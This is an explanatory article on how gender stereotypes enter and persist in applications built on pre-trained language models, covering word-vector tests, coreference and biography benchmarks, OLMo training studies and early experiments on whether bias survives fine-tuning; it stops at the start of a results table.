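# Gender stereotypes in applications built on pre-trained models

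## How an application is built on a pre-trained model, and what counts as a gender stereotype in it

Most AI applications that handle language or images are built on a foundation model, a large model that its developer trains once on broad data and others adapt to many uses. A translation service, a tool that ranks job applicants and an assistant that drafts hospital letters may all use the same one. The training data comes largely from the web, where text reflects old assumptions about who does which job. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, looked up 220 occupations in a sample of Dolma, an open training corpus, and found only 28 that appeared more often with words for women than with words for men.

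A model trained on such text can pick up a gender stereotype, a pattern that ties some occupations or traits to women and others to men. A common example is a model that describes a doctor as a man unless the user specifies otherwise. People who build applications seldom see the pre-training data, so a stereotype could pass into their products without their knowledge. Researchers have looked for gender stereotypes since 2016, first in word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for single words) and by 2026 in successive versions of one open model. Their findings conflict, partly because they have used "adapting a model" to mean several quite different procedures.

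### From pre-training to an application

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model receives text with a word missing, or text that stops at some point, and assigns a probability to every word that might fill the gap or come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the correct word gets a higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct word is already in the original text. Image models learn to match pictures with captions in a similar way.

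This procedure does not separate grammar from social habit. Suppose that the training text continues "the doctor took off" with "his coat" 70 times and "her coat" 30 times. A model scores best in training if it gives "his" a probability of 0.7 rather than splitting the probability evenly. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, found evidence of this mechanism in OLMo 2 1B, a small language model with published intermediate versions. Its scores on two stereotype benchmarks rose most steeply in the first 6.82% of pre-training, while it was also acquiring basic language ability. From step 2,000 onwards, its preference for a stereotyped wording was stronger when the words in it occurred together more often in the training text. That is a correlation, and the benchmarks also cover race, religion and other categories, but it fits the idea that a model learns stereotypes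 as part of learning which words go together.

A pre-trained model does little besides predict text. Developers usually adapted BERT, Google's 2018 language model, and its relatives to a task by adding a small classifier on top and training the two together on labelled examples, such as a few thousand biographies marked with the correct occupation. This further training on a smaller dataset, which changes the model's weights, is called fine-tuning.

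Changing every weight takes more computing resources as models grow. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer, because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The original model multiplies by a matrix of weights W, and the adapted one multiplies by W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 hold 65,536 in total, or about 0.4% as many. Any association stored in W stays there, though the added weights can counteract it.

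Prompting doesn't change the model's weights. The application maker writes instructions or a few worked examples into the model's input ("You screen applications for a hospital..."), and the model continues the text. Everything the model learned earlier remains, and the prompt can only affect which parts of it appear in the output.

Prompting works best on a model that already follows instructions. Post-training, the set of stages that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant, is meant to teach this. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) describes the stages for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The first is supervised fine-tuning on about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses. The second is preference training, which uses pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better, and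 raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. OLMo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO) for this stage. The last is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, such as the solution to a sum. Someone who prompts a finished chat model therefore builds on other people's data from both the web text and the post-training examples, and a stereotype could come from either.

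### Where the bias sits and whom it harms

Upstream bias is a gender association measured in a model before it is adapted to a task, for example by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" after the words "The doctor said that". Downstream bias is a gender difference in the adapted application's behavior, as when a résumé filter scores the same medical career lower under a woman's name. Papers also use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" bias, though not always consistently. In *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*, Anoop, Gangan and colleagues (2022) use "intrinsic" for bias that arises in pre-training. Thaler and colleagues use it for measurements of a model's internal representations, and count stories generated by an unadapted model as extrinsic evidence.

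The bias transfer hypothesis is the claim that bias in a pre-trained model (upstream bias) carries over into applications adapted from it (downstream bias). Researchers have tested it directly since 2021. A biased application does not confirm the hypothesis because, as Anoop and colleagues note, bias can also come from other sources, including the fine-tuning data and a poor choice of labels. For example, a résumé filter trained on past hiring decisions would learn past employers' preferences even if the pre-trained model were unbiased. To test for transfer, a study has to change the upstream bias, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the bias in the application changes too.

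Bias can cause allocational or representational harms, two terms that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces to work by Barocas and colleagues in 2017. An allocational harm deprives people of an opportunity or a resource, such as a job, a loan or medical treatment. A representational harm affects what others believe about a group and thereby the group's standing, as when a search for "doctor" returns more pictures of men than of women. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) gives an example in text, where a model writes "nurse" for a woman and "doctor" for a man in otherwise identical contexts. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) includes a subtler example, quoting a complaint about models that refer to women doctors "as if doctor itself entails not-woman".

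The same association can cause either kind of harm, depending on the product. A story generator that associates surgeons with men writes mostly male surgeons, while a hiring tool with the same association may keep a female surgeon from getting an interview. Evidence of stereotyped text is far easier to collect than evidence of unfair hiring, but it is only weak evidence that unfair hiring occurs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that benchmarks rarely measure real-world disparities that result from generated text.

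### Stereotype and skew

*Stereotype and Skew* (de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues, 2021) separates two quantities in a model's gender bias. Stereotype is the pattern of which occupations the model associates with women and which with men. Skew is the model's overall tilt towards one gender across all occupations. The paper's example is a model that uses "he" for every worker, including both nurses and carpenters. This model is plainly biased, but its bias is skew rather than stereotype because it draws no distinction between men's jobs and women's jobs.

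The stereotype and skew measures both use WinoBias, a set of sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", with the pronoun blanked out for the model to fill. Each sentence has a version in which the expected pronoun matches the stereotype and one in which it goes against it. Both measures compare F1, a standard accuracy score that combines precision and recall. Stereotype is the absolute gap in F1 between the matching and contrary versions, averaged over the two genders. Skew is the absolute gap in F1 between male and female pronouns, averaged over the two versions. In percentage points, DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, had a stereotype of 1.3 and a skew of 61.2, while RoBERTa, a BERT relative with longer training, had a stereotype of 32.8 and a skew of 9.2. DistilBERT is therefore less biased on the stereotype measure, and RoBERTa on the skew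 measure. Some of this trade-off is arithmetic, since a model that writes "he" nearly everywhere can vary little by job.

The distinction matters most when training moves one quantity and leaves the other. Gadhia and colleagues had OLMo 3 write short narratives about workers of unstated gender and found that, after all of post-training, the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the base model. The table below applies that factor to three starting shares. The shares are invented, to illustrate the arithmetic. (Odds are the share of women divided by the share of men, so 40% means odds of 40 to 60.)

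| Occupation | Women before post-training | Women after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 2% | 6% |
| Doctor | 40% | 68% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% |

The share of women rises in every occupation, and the typical doctor changes from a man to a woman. A measure of skew shows a large change. The order of the occupations stays the same, with carpenters the least female and nurses the most, but the doctor is now closer to the nurse and further from the carpenter. A claim that the stereotype persists can therefore mean only that the ranking is unchanged, even if some of the gaps have almost disappeared.

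Real chat models behave similarly. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) prompted ten of them, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, and men did in 5. The study then ranked the occupations by the gender of their characters and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, a coefficient that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. For all ten models, the ranking was closer to one based on people's ratings of how masculine each job seems than to one based on the real workforce. The gap was larger for Google's small Gemma 2 2B (0.74 against 0.66) than for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54).

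### What to compare a model with

Whether 68% women among fictional doctors is too many or too few depends on the standard. One standard is equal shares, or 50%. Another is the labour-force baseline, the actual share of women in the occupation, which varies by country. Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal (2023), in *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data*, list doctors among the balanced occupations of France and Norway, where each gender holds between 45% and 55% of the posts, so the two standards nearly coincide for doctors there. They differ more for US chief executives, 33.0% of whom are women. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, had six recent models each create a US chief executive 30 times, and between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. That is at least 44 points above the labour-force baseline and at least 27 above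 equal shares. A model that wrote 40% women would have too many by the labour-force baseline and too few by equal shares.

The choice of reference can also make a bad score look respectable. Touileb and colleagues measured how often a model's split between men and women for an occupation fell in the same band as the reference. RoBERTa-large did so for 0.31% of US occupations when the reference was equal shares and 42.81% when it was the census. All of the census matches were for occupations dominated by women. A model that tied every occupation to women would get the same score, so the higher score reflects only a skew toward women.

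The labour-force baseline also faces a moral objection. Zheng and colleagues argue that workforce shares partly reflect barriers to entry and discrimination, so anyone who makes them the target needs a reason, such as wanting to simulate the workforce. Gadhia and colleagues use US labour statistics as a reference point and state that they are not a target. Some departures from the statistics may not be harmful. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of fictional workers in 41 occupations, suggests that showing more women in high-status professions than the statistics do might count as aspirational. Unlike equal shares, the labour-force baseline can still show whether a model exaggerates real gender imbalances. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) concluded that four chat models did, and found them three to six times more likely to choose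 an occupation that fits the stereotype of a person's gender.

A stricter standard allows no assumption of gender. In "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", the grammar does not settle who was late, and a careful reader would say so. Kotek and colleagues found that their models ignored such ambiguities 95% of the time, although they recognised them when asked about them. This standard suits tools that translate or summarise text about real people, because a guess about a real doctor's gender can be wrong. It is a poor fit for fiction, where an invented doctor usually needs a name and a pronoun and no single choice is an error. Only the share of each gender across many stories can show a bias there.

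### Four fates of a learned stereotype

Adaptation may remove the stereotype. This is the hardest outcome to establish, because a model that passes one test may still show the stereotype on another. The evidence is stronger if several different kinds of test find no stereotype and later training does not bring it back.

Building an application on a pre-trained model may preserve the model's stereotypes in the application. Yahia and colleagues report a similar result for post-training, which left overall scores on their benchmarks roughly unchanged, with small shifts for some kinds of bias.

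Adaptation may also hide a stereotype without removing it. A chat model might say that women make good doctors whenever a test asks it directly, yet still write about a female doctor differently from a male one. Detecting this takes at least two measurements, one direct and one indirect. A study that used only the direct one would wrongly report that the stereotype had been removed.

Finally, adaptation may reverse the direction of the bias. Chen and colleagues found men in 82% of the stories by GPT-2 XL, an older model without post-training, whereas women are a large majority in stories by current models. However, these models differ in much more than post-training. Thaler and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison within one family. The base version of OLMo 7B under-represented women in most occupations, and the version with supervised fine-tuning and preference training over-represented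 them. The stereotype remained, because occupations traditionally associated with men gained fewer women than the rest.

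## From web text to word vectors, pronouns and biographies, 2016 to 2020

The first pre-trained resources that developers reused on a large scale were tables of word vectors. Each table lists about 300 numbers for each of up to a few million words, and a developer could download one and build a search engine or a CV parser with it. The numbers are computed from the words that appear near each word in the training text, so if "his" appears near "doctor" more often than "her" does, the vector for "doctor" will reflect that.

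### How counts become associations

word2vec, the method behind a popular table built from Google News articles, learns by prediction. It starts with random numbers for every word, then goes through the text and adjusts them so that each word's vector gets better at predicting its neighbours. Each time "his" appears near "doctor", the adjustment raises the score for that pair a little, and it lowers the score for pairs drawn at random. After enough text, the scores follow the counts. GloVe, a rival method, starts from the counts themselves and compresses them into a few hundred numbers per word.

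Words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together. The table below shows this with invented counts, treating three raw counts as a word's whole vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For "doctor" and "man" that is (6×8 + 3×2 + 6×1) / (9 × 8.31), or 0.80.

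| Word | Near "his" | Near "her" | Near "work" | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| woman | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.00 | −0.52 |
| doctor | 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| engineer | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| nurse | 2 | 7 | 6 | 0.46 | 0.84 | −0.38 |
| librarian | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0.56 | 0.80 | −0.24 |

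Nothing in these counts has "doctor" next to "man". The two words come out close because both tend to appear near "his".

This indirect route matters because counting phrases directly can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when it is unexpected. Counting only such phrases would suggest that nurses are men. In the word vectors, "nurse" is still closer to "female", because the other words that appear near "nurse" outweigh that one phrase.

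### The gender direction and the association test

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured gender in the Google News vectors using ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son". They subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, and the ten differences mostly pointed along a single direction, g. A word's cosine with g shows how strongly the vectors associate it with either gender. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute value of that cosine was 0.08, where 0 would mean no association.

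On the simpler line from "he" to "she", the most female occupations included nurse, receptionist and librarian, and the most male included captain, philosopher and architect. The occupations' positions correlated moderately (0.51) with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is, and more strongly (0.81) with their positions in GloVe vectors trained on web pages, so neither the news articles nor the word2vec method alone explains the pattern. Arithmetic on the vectors can also complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to..." with "queen", and the same arithmetic completes "father is to doctor as mother is to..." with "nurse".

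In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, published a more general test that needs no gender direction. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort paired concepts. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w gets an association score:

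s(w) = average cosine of w with the words in A − average cosine of w with the words in B

The effect size d compares the two target sets:

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the target words

In a small example using the invented counts above, X is "doctor" and "engineer", Y is "nurse" and "librarian", A is "man" and B is "woman". The scores in the last column of the table average 0.355 for X and −0.31 for Y, a difference of 0.665. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.346, gives a d of 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. The test also measures how often a random split of the target words into two equal sets would give as large a difference. Four words can be split in only six ways, so the result could be luck. Caliskan and colleagues used eight words in each set for gender, which allows 12,870 splits.

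In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words and word fragments from the web, the association of men's names with career and women's names with family had an effect size of 1.81. The effect size was 0.72 among people who took the psychological test online, but the paper warns against comparing the two figures, since one measures variation among words and the other among people. The gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States, so the vectors reflected the labour market fairly accurately. They can still cause harm, because a correct statistic such as "most nurses are women" becomes a stereotype when a program uses it to guess a particular nurse's gender.

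### Pronouns

Coreference resolution, the task of working out whom or what a word refers to, was one of the first applications in which researchers found such guesses. Translation and summarisation tools need it to keep track of people in a text. Two groups published tests for it in 2018, under almost the same title.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, the set of sentences behind the stereotype and skew scores for DistilBERT and RoBERTa. It has 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations, and the original task is to identify whom a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and this doesn't change if "he" is replaced with "she". A system without gender bias should do equally well on both versions.

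That sentence is of Type 1, in which only knowledge of the world shows who the pronoun refers to. Here, the reader has to know that people who are overwhelmed hire help. In Type 2 sentences, the grammar is enough. In "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient", "him" can't refer to the secretary, because English would then require "himself". Gender should influence a system's answers less on Type 2 sentences, since the grammar provides a reliable clue.

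Zhao and colleagues tested a system of handwritten rules, a statistical system and a neural network. On average, F1 was 21.1 points higher when the correct answer matched the stereotype. The rule-based system had the widest gaps, although it had learned nothing from word vectors. Systems of this period also used a published list of how often nouns occur with male and female words in web news, which could pass stereotypes from web text into applications. Only 9.2% of the list's mentions of "doctor" were female.

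The neural system did use pre-trained vectors. Zhao and colleagues retrained it with vectors from which Bolukbasi's method had removed the gender component. Separately, they added a gender-reversed copy of the task's training data, because more than 80% of the people referred to by a gendered pronoun in the original data were male. The table gives the resulting gaps in F1.

| Version of the neural system | Gap on Type 1 | Gap on Type 2 |
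|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.6 | 13.5 |
| Names replaced by neutral codes | 21.3 | 16.1 |
| Neutral codes and debiased vectors | 7.9 | 0.9 |
| Neutral codes and gender-swapped data | 5.9 | 2.8 |
| All three changes | 1.1 | 2.1 |

Comparing the second and third rows comes close to a proper test of the bias transfer hypothesis, because only the pre-trained vectors differ. Changing them removed nearly two-thirds of the gap on Type 1 and almost all of it on Type 2. But changing only the task data worked about as well, so the vectors were not the only source of the gap. The study also ran each version only once. WinoBias is also deliberately hard. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the genders in ordinary text, the neural system's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. Most real sentences contain enough clues for a system to get the answer right without relying on gender. Later researchers turned WinoBias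 into prompts for chat models, which do not need task-specific training.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other test, Winogender. Each of its 720 sentences contains a person identified by occupation, one other person, and a pronoun ("he", "she" or "they") that refers to one of them. One template begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though", followed by the pronoun and either "knew it was too late" (referring to the paramedic) or "was already dead" (referring to the passenger). Human readers chose the intended person 94.9% of the time.

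Replacing "he" with "she" changed the answer in 68% of sentence pairs for a rule-based system, 28% for a statistical one and 13% for a neural one. The neural system still linked male pronouns to the occupation more often (87%) than female pronouns (80%) or "they" (36%).

Rudinger and colleagues also reported that women were 38.5% of managers in the United States and 5.18% of the managers mentioned in the web-news list, while the three systems predicted no female managers. A coreference system has to pick one answer, so a moderate imbalance in its data can become a total one in its output. The researchers caution that their test sentences can show that a system is biased but not that it is free of bias.

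### Biographies

Pronoun errors seldom affect whether someone gets a job, but predicting a person's occupation could. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation. They left out the first sentence of each biography because it states the occupation. Recruiters' software might make this kind of prediction before showing a candidate a vacancy.

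Their measure compares true positive rates. For surgeons, the rate for women is the proportion of female surgeons whom the classifier correctly labels as surgeons. The gap for occupation y is

Gap(y) = P(predicted y | woman, actually y) − P(predicted y | man, actually y)

A negative gap means the classifier misses a larger share of the women than of the men. In an occupation with few women, this worsens the imbalance. Suppose 20 of 100 surgeons are women, and the classifier recognises 50% of the women and 70% of the men. It finds 10 women and 56 men. A recruiter who relies on its output sees a pool of surgeons that is 15% female rather than 20%.

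De-Arteaga and colleagues found this pattern across occupations. The larger the share of women in an occupation, the better the classifiers performed on women in it relative to men, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.86. They then deleted first names, titles such as "Mr" and pronouns from the biographies and retrained the classifiers. The gaps shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the correlations were still between 0.71 and 0.74.

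Removing pronouns failed to close the gap because other words in a biography also correlate with gender. The paper compares its deletions to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal her gender, as a mention of a women's college would in a biography. A classifier may also make errors without detecting gender. If most of the surgeons in its training data are men, it learns how male surgeons describe their work and will miss some women who describe the same work differently.

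Two of the three kinds of classifier used pre-trained word vectors. The third used only a list of the words in each biography, and its correlations were almost the same (0.85 before the deletions and 0.74 after). So the biographies, and the imbalance among the people who wrote them, can produce this gap without pre-training. The dataset became standard in later experiments on fine-tuning, which tried to separate the effect of the biographies from that of pre-training.

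### What debiasing left in the vectors

Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed a method for reducing gender bias in word vectors. For every word that should be neutral, it subtracts the part of the word's vector that lies along the gender direction, replacing w with w − (w·g)g, and rescales the result. A further step makes each gendered pair symmetrical, so that "doctor" is exactly as far from "he" as from "she", and any test based on those distances then shows no bias.

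Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked at the distances between the neutral words instead. They took the 500 words most biased towards men and the 500 most biased towards women in the original vectors, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters using only the debiased vectors. The clusters matched the original gender split with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

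The toy table shows why. The method cancels the difference between "near his" and "near her", but real vectors also summarise thousands of other neighbouring words, and words for jobs stereotyped as female have many of these neighbours in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in 2016, when they found "receptionist" much closer to "softball" than to "football". A classifier trained on debiased vectors can learn from such groupings, just as the biography classifiers could learn from words other than pronouns. The debiased vectors stopped the neural system from matching pronouns to jobs by gender, but WinoBias measures only that, so the result above doesn't prove that the stereotype was gone.

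### From word vectors to GPT-3

By 2020 developers had begun to replace word vectors with complete language models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which users could adapt by prompting alone, and included a short test of how the model associated occupations with gender. Brown and colleagues gave it openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male or female. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations. Banker, professor emeritus, mason and sheriff leaned strongly male, while midwife, nurse and receptionist leaned female.

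The model favoured male words after openings such as "The detective was a", and did so more strongly when "competent" was added before the occupation. The paper averaged the logarithm of the female probability divided by the male one, and got −1.11 for the plain openings and −2.14 for those with "competent". If the logarithm is the natural one, male words were typically about 3 times as likely as female words in the plain version and 8.5 times as likely in the competent one. Adding "incompetent" instead barely changed the average (−1.15), so the model associated competence in particular with men, a familiar stereotype.

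Developers using word vectors had to train a further system before anyone saw any output. GPT-3 produces text directly, so even without further training, a writing tool built on it could display the association that this test measured. OpenAI did not release the training data, so outsiders could not check how much of the skew was already in it.

### Tracing one corpus into one model

Researchers could make that check once the Allen Institute for AI released both Dolma and OLMo, the model trained on it. Thaler and colleagues sampled up to 100,000 Dolma documents for each of their 220 occupations and counted the gendered words in sentences that mention the occupation. They then gave OLMo 7B 23 different prompts per occupation, such as "The doctor went to", under four settings for how randomly the model picks its words, and generated 50 responses each time. They excluded texts with words for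 both genders or for neither.

The share of women that OLMo's base model gave each occupation correlated strongly with the share in Dolma, its training data. This supports the view that models learn gender associations from how often words appear together, though counting words in the same sentence is imprecise. For example, "The doctor examined her" counts as a female mention for doctors even if "her" refers to the patient.

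Simple counts don't explain everything either. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) describes an audit of 28 language models using sentences whose words have almost no correlation with either gender in the training data. From pairwise counts alone, a model would give "We appreciate that he's here" about the same probability as the same sentence with "she". All 28 models showed clear preferences in such sentences, most often for "he" in this example.

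To measure amplification, Thaler and colleagues subtracted the percentage of women in Dolma from the percentage in the model's output for each occupation, then averaged the differences. A negative number means the model's output has a lower percentage of women than its training data. They also measured how far each occupation is from an even split, whichever gender is ahead. The table gives both averages, in percentage points, for the base model and the two post-trained versions.

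| Text | Distance from an even split | Change in women's share from Dolma |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma sample | 25 | – |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 35 | −8.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21 | +10.5 |
| After preference training as well | 25 | +27.1 |

Pre-training made an existing imbalance worse by roughly 9 or 10 points, depending on the measure. These averages are approximate. A plain mean of the paper's figures for 22 economic sectors gives changes in the same directions, but of −7.3, +12.7 and +33.2. The fully trained model is as far from an even split as Dolma is, but now mostly because it overrepresents women, which the distance measure alone would not show.

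The change in women's share measures skew, and the changes by sector show what happened to the stereotype. In the base model, women's share fell by 14.1 points in installation and repair and 15.7 in farming, fishing and forestry, but rose by 2.7 in cleaning. It also fell by 12.6 points among healthcare practitioners, the group that includes doctors. After preference training, women's share was 37.0 points higher than in Dolma among healthcare practitioners, but only 7.1 points higher in installation and repair.

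Differences in the prompts may explain part of this reversal. The base model continued unfinished sentences, while the post-trained versions answered requests, such as one to describe a specific person who is a doctor. The finding that the base model shows amplification does not depend on that comparison, and Thaler and colleagues report in the May 2026 version of their study that the amplification held across prompt types and generation settings.

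## Does the stereotype survive fine-tuning? The first direct tests, 2021 to 2023

Most people encounter a pre-trained model only after someone has adapted it, so a stereotype from pre-training affects them only if it survives adaptation. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term "foundation model", Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) expected that it often would. They pointed out that nearly all of the best language systems of the time were adaptations of a few models such as BERT, RoBERTa and T5. Improving one of these models could improve every product built on it, but a flaw could spread in the same way. The report's summary states that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects.

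Its chapter on fairness is more careful and also lists the adaptation data, the choice of labels and the prejudices of the people who assign them as sources of harm. Bommasani and colleagues still expected the foundation model to largely determine many of the harms, because it supplies most of an application's capabilities and is usually adapted only lightly. They had no experiment to support this, and they called for research that could trace a harm to its cause.

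*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) named this expectation the bias transfer hypothesis and described two forms of it. The strong form is that stereotypes carry over through fine-tuning. The weak form, which the paper attributes to Bommasani and colleagues, is that the pre-trained model at least mostly determines the harms downstream. The labels are a little confusing, since "mostly determines" is also a demanding claim. The paper tests the strong form through two predictions. Changing the upstream bias should change the downstream bias, and upstream bias should predict downstream bias better than the fine-tuning data does. Both predictions could be wrong even if pre-training has some influence.

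If the hypothesis is true, the few companies that train foundation models could reduce stereotypes in thousands of applications by fixing each model once. If it is false, every application maker has to check their own data and test their own product.

### Word vectors that predicted little

Most debiasing research assumes that a better bias score for the word vectors means a less biased application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues examined this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020, presented at a conference in 2021). They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, a related method that also uses fragments of words, and then produced many versions with more or less gender bias.

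The researchers changed the bias in the word vectors in two ways. They either edited the training text, for example by deleting some sentences that pair "she" with "housekeeper" to reduce the bias, or some that pair "he" with "housekeeper" to increase it, or they moved the vectors of such pairs apart or together after training. Unlike the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, both techniques also changed which neutral words cluster together. The researchers scored each version with WEAT, the association test for word vectors, and used it to train a system for coreference resolution or for detecting hate speech. They kept the vectors frozen so that training on the task could not overwrite them, which should have made any transfer of bias to the system easy to find.

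No correlation held generally across hundreds of trained systems. In coreference, higher WEAT scores correlated moderately with larger gender gaps for word2vec, but there was no correlation for fastText. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for recall was moderately positive with one method of altering the vectors and moderately negative with the other. In Spanish, no condition gave a positive correlation for gender.

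The coreference result is the most informative, because WinoBias and the WEAT word lists both concern careers. An association between men and science is probably of little use to a hate speech filter. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with word lists taken from each downstream test and found moderate to high correlations for WinoBias, but still little or none for hate speech. So an upstream association may predict downstream bias mainly in tasks that depend on that association. A missing correlation in the original study could mean either that bias does not transfer or that WEAT does not measure the part that does.

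### Debiasing a model before others fine-tune it

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether applications are less biased if one team debiases a model before releasing it and other teams then fine-tune it without taking any precautions.

The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on one dataset with a debiasing method, then discarded the small classifier on top and fine-tuned the rest on new data in the ordinary way. For gender, they used adversarial training. A second classifier predicts a person's gender from the model's internal representation of the text, and training adjusts the model to make that prediction fail while the model learns the main task.

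They tested this on two halves of the biographies dataset from *Bias in Bios*, and by moving from biographies to coreference resolution. The table shows the gaps that remained after the final fine-tuning. The biographies column shows the gap in true positive rates, averaged across occupations, and the WinoBias column shows the gap in F1.

| Preparation before the final fine-tuning | Gap on biographies | Gap on WinoBias |
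|---|---|---|
| None | 13.83 | 8.04 |
| Trained on biographies, no debiasing | 12.59 | 10.54 |
| Trained on biographies, with debiasing | 11.99 | 9.27 |

The second row is the right comparison because it shows the effect of extra training without debiasing. The extra training produced about two-thirds of the improvement on biographies. Debiasing accounts for the remaining 0.6 points, roughly the size of the variation between runs. Adversarial training during the final fine-tuning reduced the gap much more, to 9.61. On WinoBias, the debiased model did better than one with the same extra training and no debiasing, but worse than one without the extra training.

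The method worked better against other biases. In one test, a hate speech classifier wrongly flagged about 23% of harmless newspaper sentences mentioning groups such as Muslims after extra training without debiasing, and 19% after extra training with it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a recent review, cites the study as showing that upstream mitigation reduces bias transfer. This is fair for hate speech, but the evidence for gender stereotypes is thin.

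### How Steed and colleagues measured bias before and after

Steed and colleagues ran the most thorough of the early tests. They too used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it to predict which of 28 occupations a biography describes. The biographies came from *Bias in Bios*, with pronouns and other explicit markers of gender removed. They knew only each biography's original pronouns, so their results concern "she/her" and "he/him" biographies rather than people's stated gender.

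Their downstream measure for an occupation y is a ratio of true positive rates:

Downstream bias(y) = TPR(y, she/her) / TPR(y, he/him)

A ratio of 1 means the classifier recognises both groups equally often. If it recognises 70% of he/him surgeons and 54% of she/her surgeons, the ratio is 0.77. De-Arteaga and colleagues would have reported the same result as a gap of 16 percentage points.

The upstream measure uses the model before fine-tuning and sentences such as "She is a surgeon" and "He applied for the position of surgeon". For each pronoun, p is the probability that the model assigns with the occupation in place, and p₀ is the probability with the occupation masked:

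Upstream bias(y) = log( p(y, she) / p₀(she) ) − log( p(y, he) / p₀(he) )

Dividing by p₀ removes the model's general preference for one pronoun in that kind of sentence, which brings the measure closer to stereotype than to skew. Suppose that the word "surgeon" lowers the probability of "she" from 0.04 to 0.02 and raises that of "he" from 0.06 to 0.09. The upstream bias is then log(0.5) − log(1.5), or −1.10. Negative values tie the occupation to men and positive values tie it to women. (These probabilities are invented.)

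The researchers then made four kinds of change, three to the model and one to the fine-tuning data:

- They skipped pre-training and started from random weights, averaging the results of ten attempts.
- They added random noise to the model's embedding matrix, the layer that turns each word into a vector.
- They applied SentDebias, which subtracts the gender component from the model's vectors, much as Bolukbasi's method does for word vectors. A multiplier controls how much it subtracts. At 1 it removes the component exactly, and at higher values it overshoots and reverses it.
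- They rebalanced the biographies by discarding some of those with the more common pronoun in each occupation, up to the point where both pronouns were equally frequent.

### Downstream bias barely moved

If upstream bias determined downstream bias, the first three changes should have altered which occupations showed a gap. The table compares each altered version with ordinary RoBERTa across the 28 occupations. A correlation near 1 means the pattern of bias stayed the same, and one near 0 means it became unrelated to the original. Ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy was 86.3%.

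| Change | Correlation of upstream bias with the original | Correlation of downstream bias with the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
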